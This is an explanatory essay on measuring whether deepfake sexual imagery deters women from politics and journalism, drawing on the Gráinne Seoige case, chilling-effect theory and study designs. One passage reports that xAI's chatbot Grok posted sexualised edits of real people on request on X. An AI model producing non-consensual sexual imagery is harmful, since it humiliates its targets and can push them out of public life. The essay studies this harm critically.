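# Measuring whether generative AI deters people from public life

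## What is a chilling effect, and how could generative AI cause one?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or participation because they fear the consequences. Lawyers coined the phrase for the fear of prosecution and libel suits, and researchers have since extended it to surveillance and online abuse. Generative AI is software that produces images, video, sound or text on request. It can produce synthetic sexual imagery, commonly known as deepfake pornography, which is sexual pictures or video of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Many organisations say the threat of such imagery has a chilling effect on journalists, politicians and activists, especially women, leading them to speak less, leave public life or never enter it.

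Gráinne Seoige, an Irish television broadcaster, stood for the Fianna Fáil party in Galway West in Ireland's 2024 general election. Midway through the campaign, people close to her told her that a fake pornographic image of her was circulating on WhatsApp. According to RTÉ's report *Gráinne Seoige*, she said nothing about it in public and kept canvassing; she had to "repress it, shove it down and get on with the campaign". She won 5.1% of the vote and no seat. She then "withdrew from political life" and does not intend to stand again, according to the Galway Advertiser's report *Seoige speaks on election nightmare*.

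Seoige had reasons to leave politics other than the image. She called it the most devastating part of her campaign, but in the remarks The Journal quoted, she did not give it as her reason for leaving. Critics had called her a "celebrity candidate" whom the party leader had parachuted in. A year after the vote, she was still in a public dispute with her running mate over who had paid to put up her posters. She also felt that the candidacy had damaged her standing as a broadcaster. All of this appears in The Journal's *Taoiseach says it's 'sad' that Gráinne Seoige's general election run is her 'biggest regret'* (the Taoiseach is Ireland's prime minister). She had also lost the election, and a loss alone ends many political careers.

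Even AI's role in the case is an inference. Police never found out who made the image, because the people who had it would not say where they got it. News reports differ on whether there was one image or several. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case as *Incident 1419* and describes the images as "purportedly" AI-generated.

Late in 2025, about a year after the election, Seoige spoke about the abuse in a public statement and a newspaper interview. In January 2026 she described it on television and then before the media committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament. *Gráinne Seoige contacted by 'hundreds' of victims after sharing AI sexual abuse ordeal* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports her evidence to the committee, in which she described a retreat that no record of her speeches or votes would have shown. For months she had worn a surgical mask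 to go shopping, and she wondered whether each man she met had seen the image. She said that if a woman asked her now whether to run for office, she would tell her not to. By October she was presenting a television documentary on the subject, reviewed in *Deepfake Ireland on Virgin Media* (The Irish Times, 2026). Any account of chilling effects has to explain how the same person fell silent, carried on, withdrew, and then spoke more publicly about the abuse than almost anyone in the country.

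### Fear in American free-speech law

The idea that threats make people censor themselves is very old. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the modern American phrase "chilling effect" to a 1951 law review article and the Supreme Court's free-speech cases of the following two decades. In the best-known of these, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), Justice William Brennan reasoned that Alabama's libel law would make critics of officials "steer far wider of the unlawful zone". If they had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or face ruinous damages, they would withhold even true criticism for fear of the cost of proving it in court.

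Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, turned this worry into a theory. Frederick Schauer, a constitutional scholar, treated chilling as a branch of decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. His starting point was that the legal system makes mistakes. A speaker may know perfectly well that her speech is lawful and still have to reckon with a court that decides otherwise, or with the expense of winning. In symbols, let *b* be what speaking is worth to her, *p* the chance that she suffers for it, and *L* the size of the loss. She stays silent when

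*p* × *L* > *b*.

Schauer called deterrence benign when it works as intended, as when a law against fraud deters fraud. It becomes a problem when fear of the law also stops people from doing what the law protects.

American judges have accepted this reasoning when they strike down vague or overbroad laws, but they have often refused to treat fear alone as an injury that entitles someone to sue. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs said that the army's surveillance of lawful political groups during the Vietnam War had chilled their speech. The Court dismissed the case because a "subjective chill" was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm". It relied on the same sentence in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers and journalists had stopped having certain confidential conversations by phone and other electronic means because a 2008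 statute let the government intercept communications with people abroad. The majority called such harms self-inflicted and too speculative. The plaintiffs could not show that anyone had intercepted their calls, and they had little way to find out, because the National Security Agency does not tell people whom it monitors.

The Court has not been consistent about this, as *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, shows. In *Meese v. Keene*, a man wanted to exhibit three foreign films that the Justice Department had labelled "political propaganda". The Court let him sue because he had shown that exhibiting them would hurt his reputation and his chances of re-election. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, a credible threat of prosecution was enough. *Chill* argues that the plaintiffs in all four cases censored themselves, and that the Court has never stated a test that would explain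 why some won and others lost.

The judges' caution has some merit, whether or not one agrees with the results. A federal plaintiff must identify a concrete injury to a particular person and a traceable cause. Anyone who claims that generative AI has driven women out of politics faces much the same demands, and the women themselves may not know whether fake images of them exist. The *Clapper* plaintiffs similarly did not know whether they had been wiretapped.

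The legal doctrine protects speakers from the state, but the people who make fake nudes are mostly private individuals. Helen Norton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has argued for taking private threats seriously too. In *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract LexBlog reproduced, she observes that people who fear physical harm from another speaker also say less, and say it differently. Fear of humiliation differs from fear of violence, but her argument extends naturally to it.

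### Calculation, conformity and power

Schauer's inequality explains much of what Seoige did. A complaint during the campaign would have alerted voters across Galway West to the image. When she did speak out, she reckoned that it was "probably flying around at twice the speed", because people had started to look for it. Speaking out therefore had a real drawback, which she avoided in 2024 by staying silent. Her decision to stay in the race also fits, since leaving would not have removed the image from anyone's phone. Her advice to other women fits too, because it amounts to a judgement that the likely loss now exceeds the gain.

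The months she spent in the surgical mask fit the inequality less well. She described being afraid and making herself "small and unseen", which sounds more like dread than an estimate of odds. We could say that the mask lowered *p* by lowering the chance that someone who had seen the picture would recognise her. But if we can choose *p* and *L* after the event, the inequality will fit almost any behaviour.

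Penney doubts that people calculate like this. He cites a large body of experiments in which people do not weigh risks against benefits as deterrence theory requires, and evidence that most people do not know what the law says. He also cites a review that rated the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". He argues instead that chilling effects come from conformity. People who are unsure how to act look for the norm that seems to apply and follow it. Chilling therefore removes some speech and also produces speech that is tamer and more compliant, or more abusive in a group where abuse is the norm. Penney also expects the effect to grow as the threat becomes more personal.

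Some of his evidence applies poorly here. It comes largely from research on whether criminal penalties stop people from breaking the law. Those penalties are remote, whereas nobody needs legal knowledge to fear that neighbours are passing round a fake nude. The positive half of the theory fits the case better. Seoige spoke of shame, and said she had tried "the dignified silence approach" to a year of public criticism. People adopt a dignified silence when they think others expect it. Conformity may also have influenced the men who refused to help the police. She said they cared more about protecting "the lads on the WhatsApp group" than about her dignity.

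On the other hand, few threats are more personal than this one, and she kept knocking on doors. A defender of Penney could answer that candidates are expected to keep going, and that she conformed to that norm instead. That may be true, but then the theory needs to specify in advance which norm a person will perceive. Otherwise, like the inequality, it can be made to fit any outcome.

A third way of thinking starts from power. Penney briefly mentions a tradition of seventeenth-century writers, described by the historian Quentin Skinner, who held that people who know they live under an arbitrary power are already less free, even if its holder never uses it or threatens to. Deepfakes give a small version of that power to very many people. The philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen, who wrote about the harms of deepfakes in 2022, pointed out that whoever publishes a fake can force the person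 in it to issue denials and corrections that she would rather never have had to make. Seoige faced this in mid-campaign, when somebody else forced her to choose between talking about the image and living with it in silence.

Her later remarks fit this account best. In a post reported by the local radio station WLR FM, she wrote that she did not know who had made the image or how many people had seen it, and that it "still exists on people's phones". She dreaded each new man she met because he might already have it. But the account gives little help in predicting who will fall silent, because it describes a loss of freedom that exists whether or not people change their behaviour. Researchers could therefore miss the harm entirely if they looked only at behaviour, or mistake it for withdrawal if they looked only at feelings of vulnerability.

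These explanations can all be true of one person at different times, but they imply different remedies. If people are weighing the risks, more convictions and faster removal of images should bring some of them back. If they conform, it matters more how parties, editors and colleagues treat someone after an attack. If they are exposed to other people's whims, neither remedy will do much while anyone can use the tools, though an enforceable right to discover and delete the images would help. Seoige asked parliament for something close to that right, with a hotline on the Australian model and removal within 24 hours.

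### What generative AI changes

A deepfake is a picture, video or recording altered so that a person appears to do or say something that never happened. The word dates from 2017, when a Reddit moderator set up a forum for swapping fake sexual videos of famous women. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* (Stephan, 2025) distinguishes several ways of making such material. Software can put one person's face on another's body in existing pornography, alter a photograph so that a clothed person looks undressed, or generate a new scene. Most nudification tools, which make clothed people look undressed, use a model trained to predict what the person would look like naked. The model paints its prediction over the clothes, so the result looks like a photograph but doesn't show the person's real body.

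Sexual fakes existed before generative AI. In a 2016 survey of 55 women parliamentarians from 39 countries, 42% said that extremely humiliating or sexually charged images of them had circulated on social media, some of them doctored nudes. Making a convincing fake then took time and required knowing how to edit a photograph. Now a user needs no skill. Stephan reports that automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram accept a photograph and return a nude within minutes. Many nudification apps run as ordinary businesses, offering a little free use and charging for more. Developers can build these services cheaply with open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which anyone can download. Since 2022, users have downloaded more than 34,000 variants of deepfake models almost 15 million times. When Civitai, a site that hosts such models, banned 50,000 of them, its users moved thousands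 to another host.

Of the 100 incidents involving politicians and officials that Stephan collected from English-language reports, 92 date from 2022 or later. This could be because the new tools multiplied the abuse or, as Stephan acknowledges, because journalists began looking for it.

Deepfakes also require less source material than before. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, an audit of members of national parliaments across the European Union, Shultz (2026) points out that a single official portrait is now enough. Members of parliament have such a portrait because of their office, even if they never post a holiday picture, give a speech or hold a controversial view. Shultz also describes "gateway" pages, which put politicians' biographical details and ordinary photographs beside links to nudification apps, so that visitors can make a fake on their own devices in a few clicks.

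This upsets an assumption in Schauer's model. Someone who fears a libel suit can avoid it by not publishing, which is why silence is attractive. If a portrait is enough, silence protects much less. The inequality then needs two probabilities: *p*₁, the chance of an attack if a person acts, and *p*₀, the chance if she does not. She holds back when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *b*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an outspoken member of parliament has a 5% risk of appearing in synthetic sexual imagery in a given year, a quiet member 4% and a private citizen 0.5%. If appearing in such imagery is a loss of 100 units, speaking out adds only one unit of expected loss for someone already in parliament, while entering parliament, even as a quiet member, adds 3.5. A rational person would therefore be deterred mostly from entering, before she has a seat, a voting record or a public account for anyone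 to study.

Real attackers do not pick their targets at random, so staying quiet may still offer some protection. Shultz found that institutional prominence raised the likelihood of exposure, meaning that a person appears in synthetic sexual imagery or is named beside it. But leaving public life does not bring *p*₀ to zero, and governments are warning parents about posting pictures of their children. People also act on the risk they perceive, so a politician who believes that silence will protect her may stay quiet even if it makes no difference.

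Generative AI's effect on *L* is less clear. If fakes become so common that viewers stop believing them, they might do less damage to reputations. But the distress Seoige describes did not depend on anyone believing the image was real.

### From a software tool to an empty seat

People can be deterred in two ways, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. Direct deterrence is withdrawal by someone who has been attacked. Stephan gives an example from long before generative AI. In 2007, harassers sent a software developer and well-known blogger threats of rape and death, circulated doctored images of her, and published her home address. She suspended her blog and cancelled her public appearances. Anticipatory deterrence is withdrawal, or failure to enter, by someone who has not been attacked but expects to be. Shukla (2024), in *Deepfakes and Elections*, describes how the first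 leads to the second, because an attack harms its target and also signals to other women that they do not belong in politics. Shukla expects young women to conclude that entering public life isn't worth the harm.

Seoige's silence in 2024 and the time she spent behind the mask are examples of direct deterrence, and so is her exit from politics, to whatever extent the image caused it. Her advice to other women could cause anticipatory deterrence in anyone who takes it. Anticipatory deterrence is potentially much larger than direct deterrence because it isn't limited to the people attackers reach. It is also much easier to exaggerate, because an observer can't easily distinguish people it kept from standing for office from those who never stood for some other reason.

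Generative AI could change who takes part in public life through a chain of five links. The first is capability, meaning what the tools can do, for whom and at what price. The second is exposure. The third is perceived risk, meaning what people believe could happen to them and how bad they think it would be. The fourth is individual behaviour, such as dropping a subject, closing an account, resigning or declining to stand. The fifth is the make-up of public life, meaning who ends up in parliaments, newsrooms and campaigns.

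The chain can break at any of these points. A tool may exist but never be used against politicians. A woman may appear in dozens of fakes, never hear of them and behave as before. People can also perceive a risk without being exposed themselves, through a colleague's story or a news report, which is how anticipatory deterrence usually arises. Someone may be frightened and still stand for office. And if one woman decides not to stand and her party nominates another who is equally able and outspoken, the first woman has lost something, but the makeup of parliament stays the same.

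Seoige's case provides evidence for the middle of this chain but very little for its ends. The exposure is certain and the fear is well documented, but the tool is unknown. The last link is also uncertain. Her running mate won a seat in Galway West and she received about one vote in twenty, so she might well have lost without any image. Newspapers also could not report whether another woman in the constituency has since decided not to stand.

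## How can anyone measure what people did not do?

No public register lists the people who thought about standing for office and decided against it. The US government once told its privacy watchdog that it had not assessed whether a surveillance programme chilled speech, because it had "no reliable way to do so", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Researchers can estimate such effects, but only by comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise, which nobody can observe.

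### Defining deterrence

To say that a threat deterred people is to compare how many take part with how many would have taken part without it. For one group of people and one act, the difference is

*D* = average of [*Y*ᵢ(0) − *Y*ᵢ(1)].

Here *i* is any one person in the group. *Y*ᵢ(1) is 1 if she performs the act in the actual world, where the threat exists, and 0 if she doesn't. *Y*ᵢ(0) is 1 if she would perform it in an otherwise identical world without the threat, and 0 if she wouldn't. The average covers everyone in the group, including people who never came close to acting. Suppose that 10% of the women in a political party would stand for office without the threat, and 8% stand with it. *D* is then two percentage points, and the party has lost a fifth of its potential women candidates.

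For any one person, the bracket equals 1 if the threat deterred her, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it provoked her into acting. *D* is therefore a net figure. If a threat keeps four women in a hundred from standing and makes two others angry enough to stand, *D* is again two points. *D* could even be zero if many women gave up their plans and as many others came forward.

The answer also depends on which group, act and threat we study. Sitting councillors who avoid speaking about migration and students who rule out a political career are different groups avoiding different acts. To define the threat, we could compare the actual world with one without online abuse, or with one where the abuse continues but nobody has generative AI. The first comparison should usually give a larger *D*, because it also counts people whom older forms of abuse would have driven away.

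All such comparisons are difficult because we can observe only one of the two outcomes for each person, as Graham and Coppock (2020) explain in *Asking About Attitude Change*. Sometimes the other is easy to guess. If a skydiver lands safely with a parachute, we can be fairly sure what would have happened without it. We can't be as sure whether a woman who didn't stand for parliament would have stood without the threat. Researchers therefore need a substitute for that missing outcome, and the main designs differ in what they use.

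| Design | Stand-in for the world without the threat | Links of the chain observed | Kind of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective self-report | The respondent's memory and imagination | Perceived risk, past behaviour | Both, among people researchers can still reach |
| Stated intention | The respondent's forecast of her own conduct | Perceived risk, intended behaviour | Mostly anticipatory |
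| Posting records | The same person before the abuse, and similar people who escaped it | Exposure, behaviour | Direct |
| Career and candidacy records | Politicians or towns without attacks | Exposure, behaviour, make-up of public life | Direct in personal records; both in totals for a town or party |
| Natural experiments | The time before a sudden change, or places it did not reach | Any link, depending on the change | Both |
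| Randomised information experiments | A control group chosen by lot | Perceived risk, stated willingness | Anticipatory |

### Asking people what they gave up

The cheapest method is to ask people whether abuse has made them post less, stop discussing a subject or turn down an invitation. This can uncover self-censorship that leaves no other trace, such as a story a journalist never pitched. But respondents have to remember what they did, imagine what they would otherwise have done, and report the difference.

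People asked whether something changed their views or behavior often give their overall opinion instead. Graham and Coppock discuss a 2017 Alabama poll taken after several women had accused Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. Of the registered voters polled, 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think these voters supported Moore anyway and used the question to say so. In their own experiments, people reported much less change if they could first state their overall opinion. Similarly, a politician who is furious about deepfakes might tick "yes, I post less" because she has no other way to express her anger on the form.

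Graham and Coppock recommend splitting the question in two, first asking for the respondent's present opinion and then asking what she would have answered if she had not known about the event. They checked both formats against randomised experiments. According to the *Errata* to the published article, the usual question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the two-part question in 3 of 20. A survey about deepfakes could use this method by asking a journalist how often she writes about politics, and then how often she would if nobody could make sexual fakes of her. Graham and Coppock warn that the answers still measure only what people believe about their own motives.

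Faulty memory adds further errors. Graham and Coppock cite long-term studies in which people remembered their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. A woman who once hoped to enter politics, but lost interest after watching colleagues suffer abuse, may sincerely recall that she was never keen and so report no deterrence. But people also report changes that never took place, so we can't assume that recall errors make the estimate too low.

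Survey results also depend on who replies. In an invented example, a country has 10,000 women journalists, and abuse has led 1,000 of them, or 10%, to cut back their work. Researchers survey all 10,000. Half of the women who cut back reply, because the subject matters to them, but only a tenth of the others do. That gives 500 replies from women who cut back and 900 from women who did not, so the researchers report a rate of 36%. A larger survey with the same response rates would be just as wrong, though its estimate would look more precise.

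*Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) describes the largest survey of harassment on Wikipedia before 2023 as a voluntary, opt-in survey of 3,845 contributors in 2015. Of those who had witnessed harassment, 20% said they had stopped contributing for a while and 5% said they had stopped altogether. Because respondents chose to take part, these figures show that some people withdrew, but not what share of all contributors did. UN Women's survey of women journalists and activists didn't use a random sample either, so it needs the same caution.

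### The people a survey cannot reach

A survey of people still in public life is unlikely to reach those who left for good. In another invented example, 1,000 women are considering a public role. Fear of abuse stops 100 from entering, and abuse later drives out 90 of the 900 who do enter. Public life loses 190 of the 1,000 women, or 19%, but a survey of the 810 who remain would find no exits.

This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who stayed. A researcher makes it by asking current members of parliament how much abuse affects women in politics, since the women it affected most may have left. The 810 who stayed are probably tougher than average, or luckier, or better supported by their parties. If they say they have learned to live with the abuse, that may be true of them but not of the 190 who left.

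A better design would follow all 900 entrants from their first day. It would find the 90 exits, a rate of 10%, but miss the 100 women who never entered. To find them, a researcher would have to sample the original 1,000 before they decided whether to enter. This is hard because people considering a public role don't appear on any list. Party members, law students and local campaigners are possible substitutes, though some women will have ruled out public life before joining even these groups.

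The example also assumes we know why each woman left or stayed away. In real life, some of the 190 would have left anyway, as Seoige might have after losing her election, so counting exits is not enough to estimate *D*.

Surveys can understate deterrence because people who were deterred from public life are missing from the sample, and they can overstate it because victims are more likely to volunteer to take part. The same survey can have both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

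### Asking people what they would do

Researchers can reach people who have not yet entered public life by asking what they would do in future. In research on state surveillance, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* described four hypothetical situations to internet users and asked how each would affect their lawful activities online. Similarly, a survey could describe an attack on a local councillor using synthetic sexual imagery and ask women whether they would still stand for the council. Such surveys measure perceived risk and intended behaviour. Because everyone answers about the same situations, researchers can compare one threat with another.

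Respondents face no consequences for saying that they would or would not stand for office. Those who have just read about deepfakes may also give them more weight than they would in an actual decision, when they would also be thinking about money, family and their chances of winning.

Few of the people who express political ambition ever become candidates. Verasight's *Seven in ten say they're unlikely to ever run for office*, a US poll from July 2025, found that 3% of adults definitely wanted to run in the future and another 13% said they might. In Bondeli's US survey for *Threats of Violence and Political Ambition* (2024), only 28 of the people who answered a question about running, or 0.6%, had ever run. The two samples differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. A threat could therefore considerably lower stated ambition among people who would never have run, without reducing the number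 of candidates. It could also deter a few serious contenders while barely changing average stated ambition.

Two accurate surveys of political ambition can differ widely because of how they word the question, too. In Change Research's *The Gender Gap in Political Ambition Persists in 2026* (2026), 36% of men and 20% of women said they had thought about running. These shares are much larger than Verasight's 3% because more people have thought about running than definitely want to.

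To reduce prompting, Bondeli asked people early in his survey, before any mention of danger, to explain in their own words why they had not run for office. Some brought up harassment or violence. These answers are better evidence than prompted ones that the worry was already on people's minds, though people may still misjudge their own reasons.

### What people do after an attack

Posting records avoid some of these problems, since researchers can see what people did instead of asking them. But the records can still mislead, because people who post more attract more abuse. Comparing across users, we might find that the most abused are the most active and wrongly conclude that abuse encourages speech. Comparing one user's activity before and after abuse could produce the opposite mistake. If abuse tends to arrive in someone's busiest week, the next week will usually be quieter whether or not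 the abuse had any effect.

Smirnov and colleagues found this pattern on Wikipedia. They examined 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors, in six languages. Editors who received a toxic comment were most active about 24 hours beforehand, probably because the comment was a reaction to something they had just written. To allow for this, the researchers matched these editors with others who had been equally active over the previous 100 days and then received an ordinary comment. They counted the days on which each person made at least one edit, and calculated

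Δ = (After − Before, toxic comment) − (After − Before, ordinary comment).

The first bracket is the change among editors who received abuse, and the second is the change that would probably have happened anyway. On the English Wikipedia, a toxic comment reduced an editor's activity by 1.2 days over the next 100 days. The reduction ranged from 0.3 days on the Italian edition to 1.9 on the French. Editors were also more likely to quit after a toxic comment, at every stage of their time on the site.

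The matching makes this much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but two equally active editors can still differ in other ways. For example, a bitter dispute may cause an editor both to be insulted and to give up.

This method can underestimate how much deepfakes deter people. The second bracket is meant to show what happens without the threat, but people who merely hear of an attack may also go quiet. Suppose women who appear in fakes lose three active days and their frightened colleagues lose one. The formula then gives a loss of two days, because it subtracts the colleagues' lost day as though it were ordinary background change. The underestimate grows with the amount of anticipatory deterrence.

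Counts of posts can also mislead. *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2022) controlled for how visible and active an account was, and found that victims of toxic replies were more likely than other users to join the conversation and to answer in a toxic way. Users with verified accounts were less likely to take part. A researcher who only counted posts would treat an angry exchange as a sign of resilience, and would miss a politician who posts as often as ever but has stopped mentioning abortion or migration, because finding that kind of self-censorship requires reading what people write.

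### Careers and candidate lists

Records of who holds office, who stands again and who appears on a party's list come closer to measuring the final link, the make-up of public life. In *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo used fourteen years of data on Italian mayors to test whether women in office suffer more violence. Because towns that elect women may differ from towns that elect men, they focused on very close races between a woman and a man. Luck largely decides such races, so the towns that elected women should be similar to those that elected men. Women who narrowly won were about three times as likely to be victims of violence as men who narrowly won.

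The same study found that women who had suffered attacks were less likely to seek re-election, which is evidence of direct deterrence. But a close election makes only the mayor's sex nearly random, not the attackers' choice of which women to target. If attackers prefer mayors who are already unpopular or isolated, some of those mayors would have left without any attack.

Career records begin when someone takes office or stands for it, so they leave out anyone who never came forward. Researchers can partly get round this by studying totals. In *Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?*, Alizade, Ellger and colleagues (2026) compared crimes against politicians with the share of women on German local party lists. If fewer women come forward after attacks nearby, that share should fall, even though researchers can't identify the women who stayed away.

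However, measuring women's share of candidates can miss deterrence. If 30 women and 70 men would normally stand in a town, and violence deters one in ten of each, the lists will hold 27 women and 63 men. Women still make up 30% of candidates, even though ten people have withdrawn. The share also stays the same if a party replaces a woman who dropped out with another woman. And if one attack makes the national news, it may frighten women in every town. Comparing towns that had attacks with towns that did not would then miss this shared fear.

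### Sudden changes as natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes a threat on a known date, or only in some places, which creates something like an experiment. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the June 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance in this way. It found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on topics that raised privacy concerns fell afterwards. The study measured what readers did without recruiting them or asking them to remember or predict anything. But other changes at about the same time, such as in the public's interest in the topics, could also explain a fall like this. The Cato Institute notes that writers also reported censoring themselves in that period, and argues that we can be more confident when self-reports and measured behaviour agree. That is reasonable as long as the two methods don't share a source of error.

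Comparing places with different laws can help rule out coincidence. *Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) tested whether laws deter people from doing things that remain legal. Canes-Wrone and Dorf knew of no data on speech from before and after a restriction, so they studied abortion, using more than two decades of records from US states with different laws. Where states banned late abortions, legal abortions in roughly the last month before the limit also fell. If the bans had affected only what they prohibited, the number of these abortions should have stayed level or risen slightly, as some women moved their appointments earlier. Bills that failed to pass had no such effect, which suggests that the drop was caused by the laws rather than the publicity around them.

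Synthetic sexual imagery is harder to study in this way. A statute has a text and a date, so a researcher can look for changes just outside its reach, but a deepfake threat has no such boundary. Publicity is also part of how the threat works, so subtracting its effect would make little sense.

Some shocks do have clear dates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied the spring of 2025, when the US Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made sharing such imagery a federal crime. MrDeepfakes, the best-known deepfake pornography site, closed a week after the bill's passage had become all but certain. On three other forums, the researchers compared sections for synthetic imagery with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of sections for other pornography that estimates what would have happened without the shocks. People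 shared and requested more synthetic imagery. Because the law and the closure came almost together, no one can separate their effects. The study also measures only the supply of images, which belongs to the exposure link, and women may have felt safer because of the new law even as the images multiplied.

A more promising shock came in December 2025, when xAI let its chatbot Grok edit pictures on the social network X. Users could ask for a sexualised picture of someone in a public reply, and Grok would post it in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found synthetic sexual imagery in about 3% of the 50,000 conversations in which Grok produced an image. Its data begin in February 2026, so it has no baseline from before the change, and it counts images and targets, not people who stopped posting.

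Someone with older records could also compare posting before and after the new feature. If women posted fewer photographs of themselves on X after December 2025, while men on X and women on other networks posted as many as before, the feature would be a plausible cause. But women may have been leaving X for other reasons, and a politician who moves her account to another network hasn't withdrawn from public life.

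### Experiments and the numbers they need

In a randomised information experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read about either attacks on politicians or something neutral, then ask how willing they are to stand for office. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, in unmeasured traits as well as in age or party, so the difference between their answers is an unbiased estimate of the information's effect. Reverse causation can't arise, because the researchers decide who reads what.

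The experiment still doesn't estimate *D*. People in the control group have seen the same news as everyone else, so comparing the groups measures the effect of hearing more about a threat, not what would happen if the threat didn't exist. The information can even reassure people. Bondeli refused on ethical grounds to deceive his respondents, so he gave them the true figure for how many politicians receive death threats, which was lower than most had thought. The outcome is also usually a stated intention, which has its own weaknesses. Some researchers therefore add a small test of behaviour. Alizade and colleagues offered a page on how to become a candidate and recorded who opened it.

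The number of participants decides what an experiment can detect. Return to the party in which willingness to stand falls from 10% to 8%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and want an 80% chance, known as power, of detecting one that is real. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

*n* = 7.85 × [*w*₀(1 − *w*₀) + *w*₁(1 − *w*₁)] ÷ (*w*₀ − *w*₁)².

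Here *w*₀ is the share willing to stand in the control group and *w*₁ the share in the group that reads about the threat. The number 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% standards. The term in square brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance. With shares of 0.10 and 0.08, the study needs about 3,200 people per group, or 6,400 in total. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large requires roughly four times as many people.

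Most claims about deepfakes go further and say that the threat deters women more than men. To test this, researchers need four groups, women and men with and without the information, and have to compare the change among women with the change among men. This comparison is less precise because chance variation in all four groups affects it. If the rate among women falls from 10% to 8% while the rate among men stays at 10%, each group needs about 6,700 people, or about 27,000 in total.

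A study needs more people when the outcome is rarer. The table shows how many people are needed to detect a fall of one-fifth from several starting rates.

| Outcome | Starting share | Share after the fall | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running (women, Change Research) | 20% | 16% | 1,400 |
| Is willing to stand (invented example) | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Definitely wants to run (Verasight) | 3.3% | 2.64% | 10,400 |
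| Has ever run (Bondeli's respondents) | 0.6% | 0.48% | 58,500 |

A null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect. With 500 people per arm, an experiment has about a 20% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8%. If both groups came out at exactly 10%, the usual margin of error would be 3.7 points either way, so the result would be compatible both with no effect and with a threat that deterred a third of the potential candidates. An experiment of this size that does detect a true two-point fall will overstate it, because only a difference of about 3.5 points or more counts as statistically significant.

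Researchers need fewer respondents if they ask the same question before and after giving people the information. Bondeli did this with a four-point scale. The first answers accounted for about 75% of the variation in the second, and removing that variation cuts the required sample to roughly a quarter. Even so, his 4,582 respondents were too few to establish whether the effect on personal ambition differed between women and men.

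Another solution is to recruit people who are more likely to stand, such as party members or students on campaign courses, so that the outcome is less rare. Such people are hard to find in large numbers, and the earlier studies of this kind that Bondeli lists had between 317 and 1,387 participants. He also points out that people who join a party or attend a training event may already have taken the unpleasantness of politics into account. An experiment limited to such people could correctly find no deterrence among them even if that unpleasantness had kept many other women away.

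## How many public figures appear in synthetic sexual imagery?

Exposure is the easiest step in the chain to count, because deepfake sites label their pages with their targets' names. The broadest count so far is Benjamin Shultz's audit for the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, published in September 2026. He found 138 women and nine men in the European Union's national parliaments who appeared in synthetic sexual imagery or whose names appeared beside it. For most of them, he did not find an actual picture.

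### Searching for 5,872 names

Between 16 and 20 July 2026, Shultz searched for 5,872 sitting members of the lower or only chambers of all 27 national parliaments, about 94% of the total. He left out independents, members outside any party group and non-binary members because there were too few for statistical analysis. He searched 160 websites known to host deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or candid sexual photographs of women in public life. Eight custom Google search engines, each limited to 20 of the sites, returned the results automatically, so he never had to download an image or contact anyone who made one. Of the 160 sites, 36 produced hits.

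Shultz sorted the hits into six categories:

1. The site was hosting a fake at the time.
2. A gateway page linked the member's name to a nudification tool and supplied photographs to use in it.
3. A gateway page did the same without the photographs.
4. Google's index still held a search result that led to a page about the member or to a request for a fake of them.
5. Google's index held a result, but no such page or request.
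6. The authorities had taken down the whole site.

A member with a hit in any category counted as exposed.

To check for false matches, he ran 100 invented names through the same search. Seven turned out to belong to real adult performers, and the other 93 produced nothing.

He then used Firth-corrected logistic regression to analyse who was exposed. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with one characteristic while the others stay fixed. Firth's correction offsets its tendency to exaggerate effects when the outcome is rare. The model included gender, age, political orientation, seniority, migration background guessed from the member's name, and whether the country had a law specifically about deepfakes. With the other characteristics held fixed, women's odds of exposure were 33 times men's.

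### Is a woman really 33 times as likely to be exposed?

If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The odds are close to the probability when *p* is small, but the difference increases as *p* grows. If half of one group and a tenth of another were exposed, the first group would be five times as likely to be exposed, but its odds of exposure would be nine times as high.

Anyone can check the figure roughly from the published counts. Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, gives the share of women exposed as 7.3%, which implies that Shultz searched for about 1,890 women and 3,980 men. The crude odds ratio, which takes no account of age, party or anything else, is therefore

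(138 ÷ 1,752) ÷ (9 ÷ 3,973) ≈ 35.

The ratio of the probabilities is about 32, so "33 times more likely" is a fair description here, even though 33 is strictly an odds ratio.

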